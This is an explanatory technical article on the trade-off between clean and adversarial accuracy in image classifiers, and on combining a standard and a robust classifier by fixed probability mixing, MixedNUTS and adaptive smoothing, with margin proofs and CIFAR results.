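# Combining a standard and a robust classifier without retraining them: fixed mixing, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing

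## Why robust classifiers lose accuracy

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A good one labels most ordinary photographs correctly but mislabels almost all of them after an attacker makes small, deliberate changes. Researchers know how to train networks that resist such changes, but these robust networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. To address this loss of accuracy, researchers can keep two trained networks, one accurate and one robust, and combine their outputs. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, and its collaborators published three methods for doing so in 2023 and 2024, called mixing with a fixed weight, MixedNUTS, and adaptive smoothing.

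### Adversarial examples

CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 10,000 images for testing. Each pixel is stored as three brightness values between 0 and 255. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower every value by at most 8. A person would hardly notice, but an attacker who can compute how the network's output responds to each pixel can choose thousands of tiny changes that all push it towards the same wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the limit on the change is the attack radius, ε. Here ε is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The meaning of the radius depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. This example uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Another common choice is the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of all the changes together.

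A classifier is robust at an image if its label stays the same for every change within the radius. A program that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere, so researchers report two scores that also require correct labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the radius. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

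Inside the classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here about 0.42. An attack succeeds when it closes this gap and the second-ranked class overtakes the first. Margins matter for mixing because a model with a wide margin can override the other model's prediction.

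### Training for robustness

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average loss on the training images small. The result is a standard classifier. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the loop, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

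For each batch of images, the training program first looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps that increase the loss, bringing the image back inside the radius after any step that leaves it. The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

Adversarial training amounts to adding training data of the most confusing kind, and when there are few training images it sometimes improves accuracy on clean images too. Tsipras and colleagues saw this benefit most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As they added training images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images than the standard ones. On the full training sets, training against a stronger attacker lowered clean accuracy further.

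Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this tension into a training method with an explicit dial. They split the robust error into two parts. The natural error counts the images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error counts the images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so that an attacker can carry them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

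$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(X),f(X'))\Big\}$$

The first term compares the output with the true label. The second compares the output on the clean image with the output on the worst nearby image, without using the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Raising 1/λ gives more weight to agreement between the two outputs and less to matching the label.

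On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 with a small network. Robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the loss seems to depend on how hard the task is. Even a small change to 1/λ requires training another network, and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, though faster variants exist.

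Randomized smoothing avoids this because it works on an already-trained classifier at prediction time. The user adds random noise, usually Gaussian, to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy, and takes the most common class. A small shift of the input hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote shares change only gradually. The user can use the size of the majority to prove a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation changes the prediction. But the noise also has drawbacks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* that it can lower both clean and robust accuracy, and that in the limit of large noise the smoothed classifier gives every input the same label. Smoothing a linear classifier with zero-mean noise leaves it unchanged.

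### What the benchmarks measure

Without a proof of robustness, measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on one TRADES network with a clean accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 84.0% under their run of the Carlini–Wagner attack but 48.9% under PGD with 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack therefore gives almost no information about robustness, and even a strong attack gives only an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain under a better one.

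The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a PGD that tunes its own step size; one aims at any wrong class and the other at particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. It lists each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, year and any use of extra training data.

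### The size of the loss

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) pairs two CIFAR-100 models that show how large the loss in accuracy can be. The standard model, a ResNet-152, has a clean accuracy of 91.38% and a robust accuracy of 0%, meaning that AutoAttack at 8/255 defeats it on every test image. The robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 that was the most robust CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench at the time, has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.67%. It misclassifies 2,478 of the 10,000 clean test images, compared with 862 for the standard model.

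Not all of that 16-point difference comes from robust training. The networks also have different architectures, and the ResNet-152 was pre-trained on a much larger image collection. RobustBench doesn't show how much each factor contributes, because it lists no standard version of each network for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matches nearly all of RobustBench's 186 robust models to a published clean accuracy for a standard network of the same or a related architecture.

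| Benchmark and attack radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to a matched standard network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

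The CIFAR-100 row should be read with caution because only 10 of its 38 models have an exact match. For the rest, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network. All the reference figures also come from other people's papers and code, with different training recipes. Still, gaps of roughly 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 8 on the main CIFAR-10 track are hard to explain by mismatched architectures alone. The robust entry closest to the best standard model on that CIFAR-10 track is 4.27 points behind, and it is itself a mixture of a standard and a robust classifier.

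### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss is inherent or a shortcoming of current methods. Tsipras and colleagues argued that it is more or less inherent, using an invented classification task. The label y is +1 or −1, and one feature of the input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other d features is nearly useless alone, because it is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is tiny. Averaging these features cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average alone predicts the label more than 99% of the time.

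If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, each weak feature points to the wrong class as strongly as it pointed to the right one before, and a classifier that relies on their average is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature stays reliable because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without an attack. The theorem shows that any classifier on this task with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data does not help, because this limit comes from the data distribution itself.

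Zhang and colleagues give an even starker example. They divide a line into intervals of width ε and alternate the labels. The perfect rule makes no clean errors, but an attacker can move any point into the next interval, so its robust error is 100%. A rule that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no rule has a lower robust error.

In both constructions the two classes touch or overlap. To test whether this is also true of real images, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between test and training images, well above the attack radius of 0.031. The smallest distances in MNIST, the house-number set SVHN and a reduced ImageNet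 were also well above the attack radius, after they excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists when classes are separated. If classes lie at least 2r apart, the classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so a perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, and its label doesn't change. On this view, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training. The robust training methods they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and adding dropout, a common technique against overfitting, narrowed that difference for two of them.

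The proof is sound, but it relies on the distance to every possible image of a class, and anyone building a classifier has only a sample. The closest practical method, labelling an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, reaches only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, as Bai and colleagues note in their work on adaptive smoothing. Yang and colleagues themselves say that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution, and they did not measure CIFAR-100, where the observed loss is largest. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed for such a result. Even where a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may owe part of their accuracy to fragile features, and will lose that part when robust training removes those features.

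Recent work has not settled why robust classifiers lose accuracy or whether they must. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the trade-off theorem only for some distributions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) links the loss to the features that models learn, citing work by Ilyas and colleagues on features that predict well but break under small changes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) reports Nakkiran's proposal that robust classification needs more complex functions than the networks in use can represent. According to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), Stutz and colleagues dispute that the conflict is necessary, distinguishing adversarial examples that still resemble natural data from those that do not. *Robust Alignment*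 (2026) calls the trade-off inherent to adversarial training but also cites theoretical work that challenges it.

Yang and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about what is possible on clean, well-separated benchmarks, but Tsipras and colleagues better describe what happens when people train networks. In Bunzel's comparison of models with matched architectures, a robust model outperformed its standard counterpart in only two cases, each by about 0.4 points. Mixing doesn't depend on who is right, since it combines two existing networks whatever the gap between them. If someone did train a single network that was both accurate and robust, mixing would add little.

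### What "training-free" means

Bai and colleagues describe MixedNUTS as training-free because it leaves the weights of both base classifiers unchanged and adds no new network. It still requires choosing four numbers by trying combinations on a modest set of images. Three are for a formula that reshapes the robust model's logits, and the fourth is the mixing weight. Fixed mixing requires only the mixing weight.

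None of the three methods retrains the base classifiers. Adaptive smoothing does train a third network, which sets the mixing weight for each input, so only fixed mixing and MixedNUTS are training-free.

Both phrases assume that the two classifiers have already been trained, the standard one often on a very large image collection and the robust one through adversarial training, a slow process of repeatedly attacking the model and updating it. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, trained models of both kinds are available to download. A hospital or factory with its own images and classes may find a standard model it can adapt but no robust one, and would then have to do the adversarial training itself before it could mix the two.

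## Mixing the two models with a fixed weight

Fixed mixing is the simplest of the three methods. The user runs the standard and the robust classifier on the same image, takes a weighted average of their probabilities for each class, and picks the class with the highest average. The mixing weight, α, is the robust classifier's share of the average, a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same for every image. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, arrived at this method by starting with a repair to randomized smoothing and simplifying it to a plain average.

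### From biased smoothing to a weighted average

Randomized smoothing with zero-mean noise leaves a linear classifier unchanged, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, therefore gave the noise a nonzero mean that varies with the input. They worked with two classes, +1 and −1, and a linear score g(x) = aᵀx + b whose sign gives the label. If the noise has mean m, the smoothed score is g(x) + aᵀm. For an input whose true class is +1, the best m raises the score most.

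If m has size at most γ, it can raise the score by at most γ‖a‖\*, where the dual norm ‖a‖\* is the largest rise that a shift of size 1 can produce. For shifts measured in the ℓ∞ norm, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. With a = (2, −1) and γ = 0.1, the shift (0.1, −0.1) gives the largest rise, 0.3. For an input of class −1, the opposite shift lowers the score by the same amount.

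A neural network isn't linear, but close to an input x its gradient ∇g(x) plays roughly the part of a. The smoothed score becomes

$$g(x) + \gamma\, h(x)\, \|\nabla g(x)\|_*$$

where h(x) is +1 or −1 according to the true class. This formula needs no random sampling. It does need the true class, which is what the classifier is supposed to find, so Anderson and Sojoudi used a stand-in that they called a direction oracle. Their oracle was the label of the nearest image in a reserved set of training images. As γ grows, the predictions approach those of the nearest-neighbour rule.

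In one experiment, Anderson and Sojoudi reduced MNIST to telling eights from other digits and reserved only ten images for the oracle. With heavier Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell quickly towards 50%, no better than guessing, while that of the biased method approached the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule on both clean and attacked images. The result on attacked images probably overstates the method's robustness because, as they acknowledge, the attacks targeted the original network and not the smoothed one. They left extending the method to more classes and finding a better oracle to later work.

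Bai and colleagues did both. They first applied the formula to each class separately, so that class i had the score g_i + γh_i‖∇g_i‖\*. This had an obvious flaw, since a class with a very steep score could come out on top even when both models scored it low. They fixed it by dividing by the total weight:

$$\frac{g_i(x) + \gamma\,\|\nabla g_i(x)\|_*\, h_i(x)}{1 + \gamma\,\|\nabla g_i(x)\|_*}$$

The result is already a weighted average of g_i and h_i. Setting γ to 0 gives the standard classifier, and a very large γ gives the oracle.

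The nearest-neighbour oracle was now the weaker component. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 35%, while an adversarially trained ResNet labels about 50% of the images correctly even under attack. Bai and colleagues replaced the oracle with a robust neural network, so h became the robust classifier in the sense used here. They did not require a particular training method.

### Choosing the scaling term

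The gradient norm in the formula comes from the two-class derivation, in which h could only be +1 or −1. That derivation doesn't apply when h is a network with graded outputs, so Bai and colleagues replaced the gradient norm with a general term R_i(x) and compared four versions of it. They explain the reasoning behind each version in their longer paper on adaptive smoothing.

| Scaling term R_i(x) | Reason for trying it |
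|---|---|
| 1 | The simplest choice, with the same weights for every image and class |
| ‖∇g_i(x)‖\* | Carried over from locally biased smoothing; slow when there are many classes, because each class needs its own gradient |
| ‖∇max_j g_j(x)‖\* | A cheaper substitute that uses only the gradient of the standard classifier's top class |
| ‖∇g_i(x)‖\* / ‖∇h_i(x)‖\* | More weight for h where g is steep, and less where h is steep |

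Bai and colleagues tried each term on logits and on probabilities, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under PGD. They used three pairs of models. The first was a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and the second was a ConvNeXt-T, a more recent architecture, with a WideResNet-34 trained by TRADES. They tested both pairs under ℓ∞ attacks. The third pair was two ResNet-18s, tested under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5. For all three pairs, the constant 1 applied to probabilities gave the best trade-off. They report that the mixture halved the robust classifier's error rate on clean images in each case and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack.

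Ignoring the gradients probably works better than using them because the gradient norm measures the slope only at the input itself. A steep classifier is easy to attack, but a network can be flat at one image and steep a short distance away, still within the attack radius. There, the gradient-based terms give the standard classifier too much weight, and an attacker can search for such places. Bai and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation but did not test it separately. They also preferred the constant because the other terms require computing gradients for every prediction, which is slower and makes gradient masking more likely. Gradient masking means that a defence hides the gradients an attacker needs, so weak attacks fail and the defence looks stronger than it is.

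With R_i(x) = 1, the two weights are 1/(1+γ) for the standard classifier and γ/(1+γ) for the robust one. Writing α for γ/(1+γ), and σ for softmax, gives the mixed classifier:

$$h^\alpha_i(x) = \log\Big((1-\alpha)\,\sigma(g(x))_i + \alpha\,\sigma(h(x))_i\Big)$$

### Why the formula mixes probabilities and then takes a logarithm

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the standard classifier can add at most 1 − α to the average for a wrong class, no matter how badly an attack misleads it. Logits are unbounded, so if they are averaged instead, a large enough logit from the standard classifier can decide the result for any α below 1.

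Suppose α = 0.6 and there are three classes, A, B and C, of which A is correct. The robust classifier has logits (6, 2, 0), and an attack has driven the standard classifier's logits to (0, 20, 0). Averaging the logits gives 3.6 for A and 9.2 for B, so the mixture wrongly predicts B. When the logits are first converted to probabilities, the robust classifier gives A about 0.98 and B about 0.02, while the standard classifier gives B almost exactly 1. Averaging these probabilities gives 0.59 for A and 0.41 for B, so the mixture predicts A.

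Averaging logits amounts to multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. If the standard classifier gives the correct class a probability near zero, the product is near zero too, however confident the robust classifier is. Averaging the probabilities avoids this, because a near-zero term adds almost nothing but leaves the robust classifier's contribution intact.

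The logarithm is there for testing, because most attack programs expect logits and apply softmax themselves. If the mixed classifier returned probabilities, this extra softmax would bring them closer together. With ten classes, a probability of 100% would become 23%. Bai and colleagues warn that this can cause gradient masking. Taking the logarithm avoids this problem, because applying softmax to the logarithms of the probabilities gives back the original probabilities. The logarithm also preserves the order of the classes, so it never changes the predicted label. Users who don't need logits can leave it out.

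### The margin condition

The ceiling of 1 − α makes it possible to work out when the mixture is safe. Let y be the robust classifier's prediction for an image x. Suppose that for every perturbation δ within the attack radius, y stays ahead of every other class i by a margin of at least (1−α)/α:

$$\sigma(h(x+\delta))_y - \sigma(h(x+\delta))_i \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Then the mixed classifier also predicts y for every such perturbation.

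The proof takes a few lines. The gap between y and i in the mixture is

$$(1-\alpha)\big[\sigma(g)_y - \sigma(g)_i\big] + \alpha\big[\sigma(h)_y - \sigma(h)_i\big]$$

with everything evaluated at x + δ. The first bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at least −1. The second is at least (1−α)/α by assumption. The whole gap is therefore at least −(1−α) + α·(1−α)/α, which is 0, and no other class can overtake y. If the margin exactly equals the threshold, the worst case is a tie, so in practice the margin should be slightly larger.

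The proof assumes only that the standard classifier g outputs probabilities. Without further assumptions about g, the threshold cannot be any lower. Suppose that at some perturbed image the robust classifier's margin for y over class i is m, which is less than (1−α)/α. The standard classifier could give i a probability of 1 and y a probability of 0. The gap in the mixture would then be αm − (1−α), which is negative, so the mixture would no longer predict y.

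The condition also requires α to be at least 1/2, because a margin can't exceed 1 and (1−α)/α is greater than 1 for any smaller α. At α = 1/2, the robust classifier has to be completely certain. Below 1/2, even complete certainty is not enough, because the standard classifier can add 1 − α to the wrong class while the robust classifier can add only α to the right one. The required margin falls quickly as α rises above 1/2.

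| Mixing weight α | Most that g can add to a wrong class | Margin that h needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.667 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.429 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.053 |

The condition covers every perturbation within the radius, so a wide margin on the clean image alone does not satisfy it. Some kinds of robust classifier allow a proof that the condition holds, but for most robust networks the margin can only be estimated, using strongly attacked images. The condition also protects the robust classifier's wrong predictions, so if the robust classifier mislabels a clean image with a margin above the threshold, the standard classifier cannot correct the error.

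### A worked example

Three cases show how this works with α = 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.667. The classes are again A, B and C, and the true class is A.

| Case | Standard classifier (A, B, C) | Robust classifier (A, B, C) | Mixture, A | Mixture, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, wide margin | (0, 1, 0) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.51 | 0.46 | A, correct |
| Attacked, narrower margin | (0, 1, 0) | (0.75, 0.20, 0.05) | 0.45 | 0.52 | B, wrong |
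| Clean | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 0.572 | 0.364 | A, correct |

In both attacked cases, the standard classifier gives the wrong class, B, a probability of 1, which adds 0.4 to B's score in the mixture. With the wide margin, the robust classifier puts A ahead of B by 0.75, which is above the threshold, so A stays ahead in the mixture. With the narrower margin, the lead is 0.55, and the mixture picks B even though the robust classifier alone is correct, so mixing loses some robustness here. Raising α to 0.7 would lower the threshold to 0.429 and make the mixture correct again.

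A margin below the threshold doesn't always lead to an error. If the attack had moved the standard classifier only to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), mixing it with the robust classifier with the lead of 0.55 would still have given the correct answer, with A at 0.53 and B at 0.40. But attacked standard classifiers tend to be almost certain of the wrong label, so the proof's worst case is close to what happens in practice.

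On the clean image, the robust classifier is wrong, but it puts B ahead of A by only 0.30, while the standard classifier puts A ahead by 0.97. Weighting reduces these leads to 0.18 and 0.388, so the mixture picks A even though the robust classifier has the larger weight. Mixing raises clean accuracy by correcting errors like this one. When both models agree on a class, the mixture picks that class at any α.

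For mixing to work well, the robust classifier should have wide margins when it is right under attack and narrow ones when it is wrong on clean images. If its margins were equally wide in both cases, any α large enough to keep its correct answers under attack would also keep its mistakes on clean images.

### Changing the weight on CIFAR-10

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of α with two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ attack radius of 8/255. They trained a standard network on ordinary images and a robust one on images attacked with 20-step PGD. On its own, the standard network correctly labels 95.28% of clean images and 0.10% under 20-step PGD. The robust network correctly labels 83.53% of clean images and 44.17% under the same attack.

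They attacked the mixture in three ways, always with 20-step PGD. The first attack used only the standard classifier's gradients, and the second used only the robust classifier's. The third used the gradients of the whole mixture, as an attacker with full knowledge of the defence would.

Accuracy rose with α when the attack targeted the standard classifier, because the mixture relied less on that network, and fell with α when the attack targeted the robust classifier. The attack on the robust classifier did little harm at low α, which means that perturbations designed to fool the robust network hardly affected the standard one.

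When the attack targeted the whole mixture, accuracy was close to zero at low α. It jumped to more than 30% around α = 0.5, about two-thirds of what the robust classifier achieves alone, and kept rising as α increased. The margin condition explains where the jump occurs, since a fully misled standard classifier always outweighs the robust one when α is below 0.5. It also helps explain why the jump is so steep, because the median margin among attacked images that this robust classifier labels correctly is 0.933, which is enough once α reaches about 0.52.

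As α increased, clean accuracy fell from the standard classifier's level towards the robust one's, but beyond α = 0.5 it fell much more slowly than robust accuracy had risen. Raising α slightly above 0.5 therefore adds a lot of robustness for a small loss of clean accuracy. If the two accuracies had changed at the same rate, mixing would only have offered points on a straight line between the two models.

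Above α = 0.55, the attack on the whole mixture was the strongest of the three. This comparison helps check for gradient masking, because an attacker who can see the whole mixture should do at least as well as one who sees only part of it. If attacks on one part had done better, the mixture's gradients would have been suspect. Bai and colleagues report this result only for weights above 0.55, but lower weights are of little practical use.

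The sweep covers one pair of small networks and one type of attack, 20-step PGD. The stronger AutoAttack lowers this robust classifier's accuracy from 44.17% to 40.75%, so the robust accuracies in the sweep are probably somewhat too high. The position of the jump is more reliable than its height because it follows from the formula, not from the choice of attack.

### Choosing the weight on held-out data

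To choose α, the user needs labelled images that are in neither model's training data nor the final test set. Clean accuracy is quick to measure because the user can run both models once on these images, store the probabilities, and reuse them to compute the weighted average for any α. Robust accuracy takes much longer because the best perturbation depends on α, so each candidate value needs its own attack.

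The margin condition can narrow the search. The user attacks the robust classifier once, with an attack that tries to minimize its margin, and records the margin for each image. For any α, the share of images that the robust classifier still labels correctly with a margin of at least (1−α)/α is a rough estimate of the mixture's robust accuracy. This estimate may be too high if a stronger attack could find smaller margins, or too low because the standard classifier isn't always completely wrong. The user still has to attack the mixture itself at the few weights that look promising.

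Someone who needs a certain clean accuracy should choose the largest α that reaches it, and someone who needs a certain robust accuracy should choose the smallest. Bai and colleagues use such targets to set the lowest weight allowed in adaptive smoothing. In another experiment, they mixed a standard ResNet-18 with a TRADES network whose own clean accuracy was 84.92%, and tuned a constant weight to give 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The mixture made about a third fewer errors on clean images than the TRADES network, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.6%. They report the weight as 1.763, but α must be between 0 and 1. The number is probably on the log-odds scale used in one of their figures, which would make α about 0.85.

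Changing α later requires no training, but an α that works well for one pair of models may not suit another, because the margins differ. The user should repeat the search after replacing either model or changing the attack radius, since an attacker with a larger radius can shrink the robust classifier's margins further.

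## Choosing the two base classifiers

Fixed mixing can combine any two models with the same list of classes, but some pairs gain far more than others. The gain depends mainly on how much wider the robust classifier's margins are when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues call this difference the "benign confidence property".

### Why the margins must differ

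The margin condition protects any answer from the robust classifier whose margin is above the threshold (1−α)/α, whether the answer is right or wrong. A good threshold is therefore lower than the robust classifier's margins on most of its correct answers under attack, and higher than its margins on most of its mistakes on clean inputs.

Suppose the robust classifier's margins had the same distribution on its correct answers under attack as on its clean mistakes. A threshold that protected 90% of those correct answers would then also keep 90% of the mistakes. Running the robust classifier on a random 90% of images and the standard classifier on the rest would do about as well. With the two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s from the experiment on changing α, this random choice would raise clean accuracy from 83.5% to 84.7% and lower accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.8% to 36.7%. If the robust classifier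 were more confident in its clean mistakes than in its correct answers under attack, mixing would do worse than choosing at random.

The separation between the robust classifier's margins when it is right under attack and when it is wrong on clean images matters more than their size. If these margins are about 0.2 and 0.05, both are small, but at α = 0.85 the threshold is 0.176, which falls between them, so mixing can still work. If the two ranges of margins overlap heavily, no choice of α will separate them.

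### Margins measured on CIFAR-10

In their work on adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues measured the margins of the same two ResNet-18s. The table gives the averages.

| Images | Standard classifier, right | Standard classifier, wrong | Robust classifier, right | Robust classifier, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| 20-step PGD | 0.602 | 0.998 | 0.768 | 0.635 |
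| AutoAttack | never right | 0.986 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The important comparison for mixing is between the robust classifier's average margin when it is right under AutoAttack, 0.774, and its average margin when it is wrong on clean images, 0.434. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. A weight of 0.52 protects half of the correct answers under attack, and half of the clean mistakes still have margins below the threshold at weights up to about 0.73. Between these weights, the mixture can keep much of the robustness and still correct many mistakes.

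Bai and colleagues conclude that this robust classifier rarely makes confident mistakes on clean images, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their numbers support. Half of its mistakes on clean images have margins above 0.378, and the average of 0.434 is compatible with a sizeable minority having margins close to 1. The standard classifier cannot correct mistakes with margins that high at any weight that preserves robustness.

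The robust classifier's mistakes under AutoAttack also have fairly wide margins, averaging 0.553. These margins matter less because the mixture gets its robustness from the robust classifier and so misclassifies most of those images whatever the margin.

The original version of AutoAttack returns an altered image only if the attack changes the prediction, so it gives no margins for images on which the attack fails. Bai and colleagues therefore modified it to return the perturbation with the smallest margin found. They ran only the two Auto-PGD attacks, because FAB and Square were slow and did not succeed on any additional images. A better search might find smaller margins, so the measured values are upper estimates.

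The average margin on correct answers is slightly wider under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. This is likely because AutoAttack causes errors on an extra 3.4% of the test images, probably ones with narrow margins, and these drop out of the average.

### Why an overconfident standard classifier does no harm

The standard classifier, by contrast, is slightly more confident when AutoAttack has fooled it (average margin 0.986) than when it is right on clean images (0.982). The proof already allows for a standard classifier that is certain of the wrong class, so this does not undermine the margin condition.

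On clean images, the standard classifier's high confidence lets it outweigh the robust classifier's low-confidence mistakes. MixedNUTS goes further and treats every prediction from the standard classifier as completely certain.

The user should therefore choose the standard classifier with the highest clean accuracy. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues kept a TRADES network as the robust classifier and replaced the standard WideResNet with a more accurate ConvNeXt-T of similar size. The swap improved the trade-off without further training of the mixture. A more accurate standard classifier also lets the user reach the same clean accuracy with a larger α, which protects more of the robust classifier's answers.

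### Other robust models

Bai and colleagues tested whether the property holds more widely by comparing the median margins of robust models with different architectures and training losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Every model had a larger median margin when it was right than when it was wrong, on both clean and attacked images. The CIFAR models had tiny margins on their mistakes and moderate ones on their correct answers, so most of their mistakes had a close runner-up class.

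The ImageNet models had wider margins overall. Bai and colleagues infer that these models often give no other class a probability close to that of the top class, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and that they spread the remaining probability more evenly.

Part of the difference between datasets may come from how the margins were measured. Before softmax, the logits for each image were standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A very high logit also raises the variance, which limits how far it can stand out after standardization. With ten classes, the margin therefore cannot exceed about 0.73, however confident the model was. With 100 or more classes the limit is close to 1, so it cannot explain the narrow margins on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, the mean and variance were also computed from only the 250 highest-scoring classes. Comparing right and wrong answers within a dataset is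 therefore more reliable than comparing margins between datasets.

Standardizing also changes the margins, so the published medians do not show which α would work for mixing the original probabilities. A user who plans to mix those has to measure the original margins.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) offers separate support from research on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. The study found that robust models tend to be less overconfident than ordinary ones, and that their confidence can help a user reject wrong predictions on clean and even attacked images. Rejecting predictions this way works only if wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones, which is close to what mixing requires.

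Two findings from the same study are reasons to check each model individually. Changing a single building block, such as the activation function or the downsampling method, altered how confident the models were, so two robust models with similar accuracy may not be equally suitable for mixing. Robust models also seemed to overfit the attacks used in their training, so margins measured with those attacks may look wider than they would under unfamiliar ones.

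Lower overconfidence is not enough by itself. Robust training could make a model less overconfident by lowering its confidence equally on right and wrong answers, but this would not make its margins on right answers any easier to separate from its margins on wrong ones.

Classifiers built by randomized smoothing may be a partial exception to the pattern. Bai and colleagues used one as the robust half of a mixture and compared the mixture with a single smoothed classifier of equal clean accuracy. The tighter of their two proof methods certified more images for the single classifier. They suggest that smoothed classifiers under large perturbations are often right but not confident, and that mixing makes poor use of such predictions. They consider adversarially trained networks a better choice.

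### Screening a pair

A user can screen a candidate pair on labelled images that neither model saw in training, first checking that both models use the same classes in the same order. Otherwise, the formula might add one model's probability for "cat" to the other's probability for "truck". Many accurate models start with a different set of classes. For example, the standard ResNet-152 that Bai and colleagues used was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and they had to fine-tune it on CIFAR before mixing. If the user scores both models against the same list of labels, a mismatch usually gives one of them accuracy near chance. If only a few classes are out of order, accuracy will be very low on those classes alone.

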